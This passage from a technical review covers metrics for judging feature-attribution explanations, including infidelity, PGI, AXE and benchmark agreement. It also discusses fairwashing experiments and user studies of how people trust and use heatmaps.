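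The argument applies exactly to infidelity, because replacing n with x − I turns the error above into the infidelity formula. The one-variable network from the discussion of Integrated Gradients shows the effect at x = 2, where its output has risen from 0 to 1 and become flat. If the evaluator always lowers x by 0.1, the output does not change, so an attribution of 0, which is the plain gradient, has zero infidelity. If the evaluator always lowers x by 2, the output falls by 1. The attribution with zero infidelity is then ½, because ½ × 2 = 1, and the plain gradient has an infidelity of 1.

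Infidelity also penalises explanations that are not slopes. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the slopes (3, 1) predict every change perfectly. At the input (1, 5), the attributions (3, 5) are each feature's correct contribution measured from zero, but they predict that the output will fall by 5 when x₂ falls by 1. It falls by only 1, so the squared error is 16. Deletion with zeros gave the ranking from (3, 5) a better score than the ranking from the slopes.

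Rawal and colleagues also apply the argument to PGI. It fits less well there, because PGI uses only the ranking and makes no straight-line prediction, but a similar shortcut exists. An explainer can add the metric's own noise to each feature separately and rank features by the average change in output. This gives the best possible PGI for the top feature.

Rawal and colleagues also tested whether PGI and PGU share the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP. They used models that decide by sex or race on real records but behave differently on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates, so LIME and SHAP attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. They wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute and some naming the harmless feature, and checked whether each metric gave the true ones a higher average score. PGI failed in 3 of 10 cases and PGU in 7. Several of PGU's failures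 were near ties, such as −0.479 against −0.479, so PGU more often failed to tell the explanations apart than strongly favored the false ones. A regulator could not rely on either metric to detect the deception.

Developers can also build the test metric directly into the explainer. Kavak and Wachinger describe an explainer called DiffIG, which guides its path with a reward trained on the same combination of insertion and deletion used to test it. A high score then shows that the training worked, but it is little evidence of faithfulness in any other sense.

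The overlap between a method's starting image and a test's replacement colour can be harder to notice. Kavak and Wachinger's best method runs Integrated Gradients from 16 images of random noise and averages the results. It had the best deletion and insertion areas in their comparison, 0.09 and 0.46, while ordinary Integrated Gradients from a black image had 0.26 and 0.28. Their removal tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images. Random noise centred on mid-grey is, on average, much closer to that colour than black is, so their method started from images that resembled the test's replacement pixels. This similarity cannot account for all of the method's success, because the method also did well on tests that remove nothing, such as whether the heatmap changes when someone asks about a different class. Repeating the removal tests with black pixels would show how much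 of the gap depends on the replacement colour.

A metric that shares an explainer's objective is useful when the question is fixed in advance. If a bank wants to know how a model's output changes when it replaces an applicant's income with the average, it has good reason to choose the explainer that scores best on a metric that makes the same replacement. But that score is not independent evidence that the explainer is more faithful than one designed for a different question.

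### How far the metrics agree

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested whether removal tests and related metrics rank explainers in roughly the same order, as they would if they all measured the same thing. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explainers and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space), with several networks for each, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity.

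Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics in one family gave each explainer similar ranks, meaning ranks with a significantly smaller spread than random ones. On images, the ranks passed this test in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, for a version of DeepLIFT based on Shapley values, and for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many starting points. For Occlusion, gradient times input, ordinary DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, they passed in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time, so the metrics agreed on these four explainers only a little more often than chance.

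Changing the network or the dataset made little difference to how much the metrics disagreed. Whatever the model, a researcher who used one or two metrics could therefore reach quite different conclusions about Occlusion depending on which metrics they chose. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the explainers on each, and reporting the spread of the ranks beside the average. This protects against one odd metric, but not against a bias that most of the metrics share.

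The three complexity metrics in LATEC suggest that metrics can agree without being accurate. They agreed almost completely, but they rated heatmaps with one compact highlighted region as more complex than heatmaps of scattered dots, which Klein and colleagues thought was the wrong way round. All three metrics treat every pixel separately, so they give better scores to explanations that use few pixels, however widely those pixels are scattered.

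*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement in a narrower field. It covered models that read scanned documents such as receipts and forms, using the text, its position on the page and sometimes the image. It compared 13 explainers on 17 metrics, with four models and eight datasets, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of faithfulness metrics.

| Faithfulness metric | Correlation with the other faithfulness metrics |
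|---|---|
| Two deletion-style curves, sufficiency, faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation | Strong among these five |
| Sensitivity-n, which compares the summed attributions of random sets of features with the change in output | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity | None |
| Monotonicity | None |

Two of the low results have simple causes. Monotonicity gives an explanation a score of 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction and 0 otherwise, and a little noise produced a 0 nearly every time. Infidelity gave almost the same score to all the explainers except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that neither metric is suitable for these models.

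The strong agreement also calls for some caution because the five metrics in the top row all use the same replacement values, while infidelity adds noise. If those values gave certain explainers an advantage, they would do so on all five metrics. Saifullah and colleagues also gave the explainers the same replacement values and the same groupings of words and image patches as the metrics. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful explainer overall, and a close relative that replaces one group of features at a time was also near the top. Both directly measure how the output changes when these values replace features, which most of the metrics also measure.

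Saifullah and colleagues chose the replacement values by replacing a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features and keeping whichever values reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every candidate value removes the information in the replaced features, so any extra loss probably comes from out-of-distribution inputs. Picard and colleagues' results on photographs cast doubt on this assumption, because the values that disturbed their network least also tended to leave more information in the image. Occlusion's lead would be more convincing if it remained when the metrics used different replacement values from the explainers.

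## Scoring an explanation by how well its features predict the model

Comparing an explanation with a reference answer requires a definition of importance, and removal tests require someone to choose replacement values. Rawal and colleagues designed a metric that needs neither, called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It scores an explanation using only real cases and the model's predictions for them. If a patient's glucose and age account for a prediction of diabetes, the model should make the same prediction for most other patients with similar glucose and age.

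Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three principles. First, a score should depend on the case. The best explanation for one patient should not automatically be the best for all the others, as it is when the evaluator uses a linear model's coefficients as the reference. Second, a score should depend on the model, so the same explanation can score lower if someone replaces the network. Third, a score should not depend on how the model behaves away from real data. If two networks behave identically on real patients and differ only on unrealistic ones, such as a 21-year-old with fifteen pregnancies, an explanation of a real patient's prediction should score the same for both. Removal tests break the third principle because they run the model on altered inputs.

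### How AXE computes a score

The evaluator picks two settings, n and k, and then follows four steps:

1. Drop the signs of the attributions and keep the n features with the largest numbers.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to the case in question on those n features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those k neighbours. The true outcomes play no part.
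4. Repeat for every case and report the share of predictions that match the model's.

If two patients have different top features, their neighbours are chosen using different features, so the score is not the accuracy of a single simplified copy of the model.

In the four-cluster example that PGI handled badly, the model outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and ignores x₂. For the case at (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on x₁ come from the clusters at (2, 2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 for all of them, so an explanation that ranks x₁ first scores about 1. The nearest neighbours on x₂ come from the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The model outputs 1 for only half of them, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5. AXE distinguished the two explanations for values of k from 1 to 10,000.

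*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposed a similar score earlier. In its example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah", and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra. The explanation's sufficiency score is the probability that another photograph with a zebra gets the same label. This probability depends on which photographs the classifier is given. If an explanation of an animal recogniser overlooks marsupials, it may score well in North America and badly in Australia. AXE scores also depend on the data, so an explanation could score differently at another hospital even if the network and the patient were the same.

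Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that explanations can be verified this way only if they group cases together. If each explanation applies to a single photograph, there is nothing to compare it with. AXE avoids this problem by taking the k nearest cases, however far away they are, but distant neighbours may have little in common with the case being explained.

### The four diabetes explanations

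With n = 4 and k = 5, plain gradients scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. These scores are consistent with the network also predicting diabetes for two, three, four and five of the five neighbours, respectively. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful for predicting what the network does.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour, which is weak evidence for preferring one to the other. The difference would disappear under the right-or-wrong marking that AXE uses for a whole dataset. The network classified most of the neighbours as diabetic for each of LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, so all three would count as correct and only plain gradients would count as wrong.

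The result also does not help the doctor find out whether the patient's weight raised the predicted risk. The explainers disagreed about the sign of BMI, but AXE drops the signs in its first step, so SHAP's explanation would still have scored 1.0 with that sign reversed. In the published charts, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each label four features. Both label glucose, BMI and age, but SHAP also labels family history where Integrated Gradients labels blood pressure. If those are their top four features, the whole difference in score comes from that one substitution.

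AXE also discards the sizes of the attributions, apart from their order, as do the agreement scores that Rawal and colleagues criticise. For any one model, it gives the same score to attributions of (0.7, 0.3), (0.99, 0.01) and (−0.7, 0.3).

### The fairwashing experiment

AXE's most striking result comes from the experiment with an attack that makes LIME or SHAP attribute a model's predictions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons, while PGI failed three and PGU failed seven. The experiment used three datasets. Models for the dataset of German credit applicants favoured men, and models for the two criminal justice datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, favoured white people.

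| Dataset (number of models) | AXE when the explanation names the protected attribute | AXE when it names the harmless feature the attack promotes | AXE when it names another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (2) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62 |
| COMPAS (4) | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53 |
| Communities and Crime (4) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |

The margins are wide, the smallest being just under 0.2, but the task suited AXE. On real records, these models' predictions depend only on the protected attribute, so people who share that attribute nearly always get the same prediction, and a score close to 1 was almost certain. A lender's model would more likely combine sex with income, debts and other features, so sex alone would predict its output less well.

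The table also shows that AXE can identify the true explanation only if it is among the candidates. On the COMPAS data, the false explanations scored well above those naming other features, so a regulator who compared only explanations that left out race would have picked the one the attacker wanted. The regulator can easily avoid this by scoring every feature in the dataset, which doesn't require running an explainer, but only if the dataset includes race.

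### A copied feature

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁. With n = 1, any case has the same nearest neighbours on x₂ as on x₁, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first scores the same as the correct one for any k. The hospital table with two glucose columns in different units is an example. PGI does better here because only noise on x₁ can change the output.

AXE thus measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses the feature. It can also give a low score to a feature the model does use. With n = 1, the thermometer's printed offset scores no better than a useless feature, although a model that detects fever uses it every time. With n = 2, the reading and the offset together predict the output almost perfectly.

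Shanklin and colleagues observe that a list of important features can be read to mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to support it. AXE tests a form of the second claim. Under the second reading, an explanation that names a copy of x₁ is not wrong, because the copy is enough to predict the output.

The observational and interventional versions of Shapley values differ on the same point, since only the observational one can credit a feature that the model ignores. The interventional version is therefore useful for debugging, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). However, it tries some combinations of feature values that lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates with two correlated features. AXE's third principle rules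 out such combinations, although they provide the only evidence that could distinguish x₁ from its copy.

There is a case for AXE's side of this trade. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses the observational version, repeats the defence that this version captures dependence on the information a feature carries. Chen and colleagues add a practical use. If a bank deletes the race column, its model may still depend on race through correlated features, and attributions that spread credit across those features can reveal this. AXE could also reveal it if the evaluator keeps the race column and looks for neighbours on race alone.

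A company can use the same property to hide discrimination. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two groups, and the model approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. The table also records each applicant's district, which matches their group for 95% of the applicants in each group. With enough neighbours, an explanation that attributes the decisions to district scores about 0.95, while the true explanation scores 1. True explanations scored as low as 0.955 in the fairwashing experiment, so a score of 0.95 would hardly look suspicious by itself. If district matched group for every applicant, both explanations would score 1.

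### Models that predict alike

In their 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside. Explanations could help someone choose between these models. The follow-up also strengthens the second principle by saying that a metric should favour different explanations for two models that make similar predictions by different means.

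AXE cannot distinguish models whose predictions are identical, because it receives only the data, the model's predictions and the explanation. If two networks use different glucose columns but agree on every patient, any given explanation will get the same AXE score for both. The follow-up makes a more careful claim, that AXE can distinguish models in the set "that make different predictions".

The stronger second principle also conflicts with the third here. The two networks differ only on records where the glucose columns contradict each other, perhaps because a clerk mistyped one of them. If the data contains no such record, the third principle requires the same explanation for both networks, but the second requires different ones. An evaluator has to decide which principle matters more. A hospital that worries about typing errors should probably give up the third.

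The follow-up is a shortened workshop paper. Its fairwashing results are the ten comparisons from 2025, with the same figures, so it adds an argument for AXE but no new evidence.

### How n, k and the balance of predictions affect the score

When n is small, the score can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, suppose a fraud model flags a payment when exactly one of the billing and delivery addresses is abroad, and each address is abroad half the time, independently of the other. With n = 1, either address scores about 0.5, the same as an irrelevant feature, but with n = 2 the pair scores 1. But n can also be too large. Once it equals the total number of features, every explanation selects all of them and gets the same score.

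Rawal and colleagues suggest computing the score for every n and taking the area under the curve. This removes the need to choose n and makes the score depend on the whole ranking. However, it also combines scores that may measure different things at different values of n, as they do for the thermometer's offset.

The choice of k seems to matter less. Rawal and colleagues compared k = 1, 3, 5 and 9 on four datasets, using logistic regressions, neural networks and seven explainers, one of which returned random numbers. The four versions of AXE broadly agreed, but PGI and PGU ranked the random explainer rather well. The scores were standardised, so they give each explainer's standing relative to the others but not the size of the raw gaps. Much larger values of k would fail. In the four-cluster example, k = 20,000 would include the whole dataset and give both explanations a score of 0.5.

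Very small values of k also need care, because the published algorithm fits the nearest-neighbour model to the full dataset, including the case it then predicts. With k = 1, that case would be its own nearest neighbour, and every explanation would score perfectly unless other cases tied with it. An evaluator should leave the case out. Ties are common with yes-or-no features such as sex, where thousands of people may be equally close and the software must somehow choose k of them.

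Distance also depends on units, though Rawal and colleagues list only n and k as settings. A difference of 18 milligrams per decilitre between two glucose readings is a difference of 1 millimole per litre. When n is greater than 1, changing the unit can change which patients are closest, and therefore the score. Putting all features on a common scale first would avoid this, but there are several ways to do it.

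A raw AXE score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model makes each prediction. Rawal and colleagues say that uninformative explanations score near 0.5, which is true only if the two predictions are about equally common. Suppose a model rejects 70% of applicants and the explanation names a feature unrelated to its decisions, so the neighbours are effectively a random sample. A single neighbour has the same prediction as the applicant with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A majority vote among five neighbours matches the applicant's prediction 63% of the time, and a vote among very many matches it 70% of the time. If the model rejected 95% of applicants, an uninformative explanation would score at least 0.9.

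One solution is to compare each explanation's score with that of its opposite. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) reverse the ranking of the features, score the reversed ranking and subtract that score from the original. An average explanation then gets about zero. They tried this with a removal test on a table with ten features, which let them score all 3,628,800 possible rankings. The adjusted score put 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original score did. Subtracting the average score of random explanations did as well only when the average included more than six of them. With AXE, an evaluator would have to reverse the ranking of the features by the size of their importance values, because flipping the signs of those values would leave the score unchanged.

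### An explainer built for AXE, and the limits of its use

Rawal and colleagues argue that removal tests favour explainers that share their objective, and they present AXE as an independent measure. But one could just as easily build an explainer that optimises AXE. The diabetes data have eight features, so there are only 70 ways to choose four of them. A program could try all 70 for each patient and return the set whose neighbours best match the network's prediction. No other explainer could beat it at n = 4, and it would never need to run the network on a new input. Its explanations would be good for predicting the network's output from four features, but they could still include the wrong glucose column.

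AXE is also restricted to tables and, in its published form, to models with a yes-or-no output. Nearest neighbours on four columns of a patient table are easy to interpret, but two photographs can match on four pixels and show different things. A yes-or-no output hides differences in confidence, so a patient with a predicted risk of 51% counts the same as one with a risk of 99%. This second restriction looks easier to lift, because Rawal and colleagues allow other performance measures in the last step, and an evaluator could average the neighbours' predicted risks and measure the error.

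Nobody outside the group appears to have published a test or critique of AXE by late 2026. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight faithfulness criteria, including PGI and PGU but not AXE. Independent researchers could set networks' weights by hand, run the networks on data with strongly correlated features, and measure how often AXE favours a feature that the network never uses.

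## People as judges of explanations

AXE predicts a model's output from an explanation, and in some user studies, people do the same. Researchers also use "human evaluation" to mean showing readers a few explanations, asking users to rate them, or giving users a real task to do using the explanations.

| Activity | What a good result can establish | Where selection or subjectivity enters |
|---|---|---|
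| Authors show examples | The explainer can produce explanations like these | Authors pick the cases and readers judge them by eye |
| Users rate explanations | These users liked or trusted them | Ratings depend on the user, the task and the wording |
| Users predict the model (forward simulation) | The users learned something that helps them predict it | Researchers pick the cases, and users may already know the subject |
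| Users do a real task | The users do it better with the explanation than without | Researchers pick the task, the users and the comparison |

None of these results shows directly that an explanation is faithful.

### Examples chosen by authors

Researchers judged early heatmaps mostly by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that the papers introducing Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and other successors to the plain gradient offered no quantitative evaluation. The heatmaps became cleaner, but a cleaner heatmap does not necessarily show more accurately what the network computes.

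Adebayo and colleagues later showed that a sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. They trained a network on handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels, so it could only guess on new images. For a picture of a zero, many of the heatmap methods still highlighted the shape of the zero, much as they did for a properly trained network. A person who saw only one of these heatmaps would probably have judged it a good explanation.

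Dembinsky and colleagues add that developers who inspect their own systems are prone to confirmation bias. This bias matters less when the example counts against the explainer. The picture of the zero, even if it is untypical, shows that a heatmap can be sensible when the network has learned nothing.

### Ratings of trust and understanding

The obvious way to find out whether people like or trust an explanation is to ask them, but their answers depend on more than the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues report that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task (citing Franklin and Lagnado) and with the participant's cultural background (citing Peters and Carman). An average rating of four out of five therefore partly reflects the participants and their task.

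People also accept explanations that have no content. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if told the researcher was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed.

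Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in a meal-planning app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got fuller ones that mentioned things like calorie needs and how certain the system was.

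| Number out of 10 who … | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in IT. But the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the fuller explanations didn't describe a real system. Eiband and colleagues suggest that later studies compare explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether people respond to the content or merely to being given a reason.

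Explanations do not always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations were less inclined to follow the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. People may be harder to sway on songs than on nutrition, where few have a firm opinion. According to Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, a review by Rong and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a random one.

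Ratings of one's own understanding are also prone to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices until they have to explain them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP. They showed participants 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and SHAP values for its features. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it.

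SHAP may encourage the illusion of understanding because it gives each feature one number per applicant, which hides how features interact. A user who sees that a bad credit record raised the risk for three applicants might assume that it raises the risk equally for everyone. The lower rating after a test may also be inaccurate, since a hard test could lower the confidence of someone who had understood well. But a single rating taken before any test is a poor measure of understanding.

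Kares and colleagues found a similar gap. After instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of their participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps. When they then had to predict whether the classifier would be right about an image, they were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

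If a computed score is a good guide to usefulness, people should perform better with explanations that score well. Three groups of researchers tested this on images and found no clear link between score and performance, although they used different tasks and different scores.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a forward simulation task in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images, and repeated the whole process three times in total. The new images had no heatmaps, because an explanation can reveal the prediction. For example, an explainer that marked the left side for every husky and the right side for every wolf would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier worked.

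The experiments involved 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the checks for the main analyses. One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the last round, people who had trained without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs, compared with 84% for those who had trained with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to colour broad regions of the image. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for this classifier but among the most useful for a classifier of leaves. No method helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

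Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative correlation between each method's usefulness and its deletion score. This correlation rests on few data points, from six methods on three datasets, and deletion is only one removal test. The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions predicted usefulness better. A heatmap can show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not which ear shape it associates with a red fox.

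Kares and colleagues gave each of 166 computing graduates heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how accurate the classifier was on that kind, and said which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. The three groups gave similar ratings for trust and satisfaction. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy best, with an average error of 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for Guided Backprop and 21 for LIME. However, Guided Backprop came first on four of the seven computed scores, including deletion.

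Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for objects whose heatmaps scored well. Of 21 comparisons, 12 were statistically significant, but in seven of these, people did worse when the score was better. This apparently strong evidence against the scores deserves some caution, because everyone saw the same 12 kinds of object and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between objects. If the classifier's accuracy on ostriches happened to be easy to guess, any score that was poor for ostriches would make it look as though poorly scoring heatmaps helped people.

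*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to real use. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. On ordinary photographs of varied objects, decisions based on the classifier's confidence alone, without a person, were correct 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence but no explanation were correct 84.8% of the time, and adding a heatmap raised this to as much as 88.8%. When the task was to check dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier's confidence alone, probably because most could not tell the breeds apart.

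Nguyen and colleagues scored the heatmaps by how well they matched a box people had drawn around the object. The correlation between these scores and correct decisions was at most 0.22, and close to zero for most combinations of method and dataset. The scores measure localisation, so the result is not evidence about removal tests. It also covers only two heatmap methods, because Nguyen and colleagues had dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot in which those heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful.

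A control condition in one study shows why people's success on a task is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Some participants saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. Across ordinary and deliberately altered photographs of many kinds of objects, they made the correct decision 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for participants who used Grad-CAM.

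### An experiment that controlled correctness

In all three studies, the explanations came from real explainers, so nobody knew how correct they were. For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues made explanations whose correctness they could set exactly. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them line charts of 200 points. Each chart was a random wiggle with a peak or valley added somewhere in a stretch of 30 points. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys, so people could not easily find the added one by themselves. A simulated AI put charts with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B.

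A heatmap on each chart showed where the AI had supposedly looked. In one group, it covered the added peak or valley completely. In the other three, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch was correct. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in every group. Even a fully correct heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it showed where the pattern was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

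Each person saw charts from only one group. They predicted which class the AI would assign to each of 20 training charts, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 test charts without feedback.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy on test charts | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
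| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55%, both statistically significant drops. At 85% correctness, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with no drop and with a drop of 10 points, which Baer and colleagues had set as large enough to matter.

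When the correctness of the explanations dropped from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the test ruled out a fall of 10 or more. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler reading is that accuracy had little room left to fall, because people were already within 4.4 points of chance at 70%. The two earlier drops in correctness lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points, which would also fit a steady decline that stops at chance.

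The averages do not show how sharply participants were split. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test charts right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

Not all of the 23 successful people could say what the AI was doing. Twelve described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. The 11 who did not describe the peaks and valleys may have learned a rule they could not put into words, which is easy to imagine with abstract charts, or they may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI.

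Self-ratings were a poor guide to performance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the two lowest levels of correctness, where people did barely better than guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Five ratings, including understanding and helpfulness, correlated with people's accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most of the correlations were close to zero at lower levels. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who predicted well. This comparison was exploratory and split 51 people into two small groups, so it needs repeating. If it holds, people who have misunderstood an AI cannot tell this from how well they feel they understand it.

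### Why the controlled result can differ from the earlier ones

Grad-CAM colours broad regions, and Guided Backprop traces edges. If people do better with one of them, it could be more faithful or just easier to read. Baer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by changing only the position of the highlighted stretch. They also chose charts that meant nothing to the participants. With familiar images, people can often recognise an ostrich or reject a wrong label however bad the heatmap is. The study compared widely separated levels of correctness, but the scores of real explainers may differ too little to affect anyone.

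A few earlier experiments had also deliberately varied whether explanations were correct. According to Baer and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues gave right or misleading explanations to people identifying birds, Spitzer and colleagues to people identifying architectural styles, and Cabitza and colleagues to people solving logic puzzles. Wrong explanations made people perform worse in all three. But these experiments compared only right explanations with wrong ones, and measured how well people did the task with the AI's help. People may have done worse because they trusted the AI too much or too little, whether or not they understood it.

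The new result is consistent with the finding that deletion scores fail to predict usefulness. A computed score can predict usefulness only if it measures correctness and correctness helps people. Baer and colleagues tested whether correctness helps people and found that large differences in correctness matter, at least for these charts. They could not test whether a computed score measures correctness, because they measured correctness by the known overlap with the pattern, which no evaluator has for a real network. Deletion may have failed in Colin and colleagues' experiment because it did not measure correctness well, which would be unsurprising given how much it depends on the replacement value.

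The control made the study less realistic. Real explainers make errors other than shifting a highlight sideways. The simulated AI was never wrong, so a correct heatmap matched both the model and the data. Every group had a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether people at 55% did worse than they would have with the chart alone.

### Faithful explanations that people cannot use

People's success or failure with an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful. They can succeed with a heatmap that ignores the model, as participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues did, or fail with an explanation that is entirely correct, as many did with the line charts. If a doctor learns to predict the diabetes network's output from SHAP's charts, the charts are useful for that purpose. But the doctor may be reading only the glucose value, and would then have done as well without the charts.

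An explanation that nobody can use has failed, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of handing over all of a model's parameters, which leaves nothing out but helps almost no one. An explanation for people has to leave something out, and only people can show whether what remains is enough for them.

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, argue that effective but incorrect explanations are dangerous and that correct but ineffective ones are wasted effort. They propose using computed tests to check the information that an explainer extracts from the model, and separate user studies to check how well a chart or a sentence conveys it. If people then did poorly with a chart, researchers could tell whether the chart or the explainer was at fault.

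This division of labour is sensible, and it would spare researchers from running a user study for every new way of calculating the same kind of explanation. However, it relies on computed tests that can identify a correct explanation. That is easy for models that are simple by design, but for a neural network the tests give conflicting results, and a user study can't show which result is correct.

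### Language models as simulated participants

Replacing the participants in user studies with language models could save time and money. Sokol and Vogt mention a proposal to do this but doubt that it would produce meaningful results, because each setting in which people use explanations is too specific. They give no experiment to support this judgement.

Language models have become far more capable since 2024, but not necessarily better stand-ins for people, because a good stand-in has to make the mistakes that people make. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people who had fully correct heatmaps got fewer than 16 of the 20 test charts right. A strong model might get nearly all of them right, and a researcher who relied on it would then overestimate how much the heatmaps help people.

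Researchers could use the data and chart-generating code published by Baer and colleagues to test whether a language model can stand in for human judges. They would give the model the same 20 training charts and 20 test charts at each level of correctness, compare its average accuracy with the human figures, and check whether repeated runs split into high scorers and guessers as people did. New charts from the same code would be safer than the published ones, which may have been in the model's training data. A close match would support using the model in place of people for similar heatmaps on similar charts, but not in place of doctors reading X-rays.

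Human ratings would be harder to simulate because they depend on the task and the person's background. A model can easily produce a trust rating of four out of five, but researchers would have to check its ratings against those of each group it was meant to represent.

A language model could be more useful as a pilot tester. If a capable model cannot predict a classifier's output after studying dozens of explanations, the explanations may contain too little information, and the researcher can investigate before paying participants. Success would be weaker evidence about the explanations, because the model might have found a giveaway in them, such as a highlight always on the left for huskies, or used information that people would overlook.

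## Testing the tests

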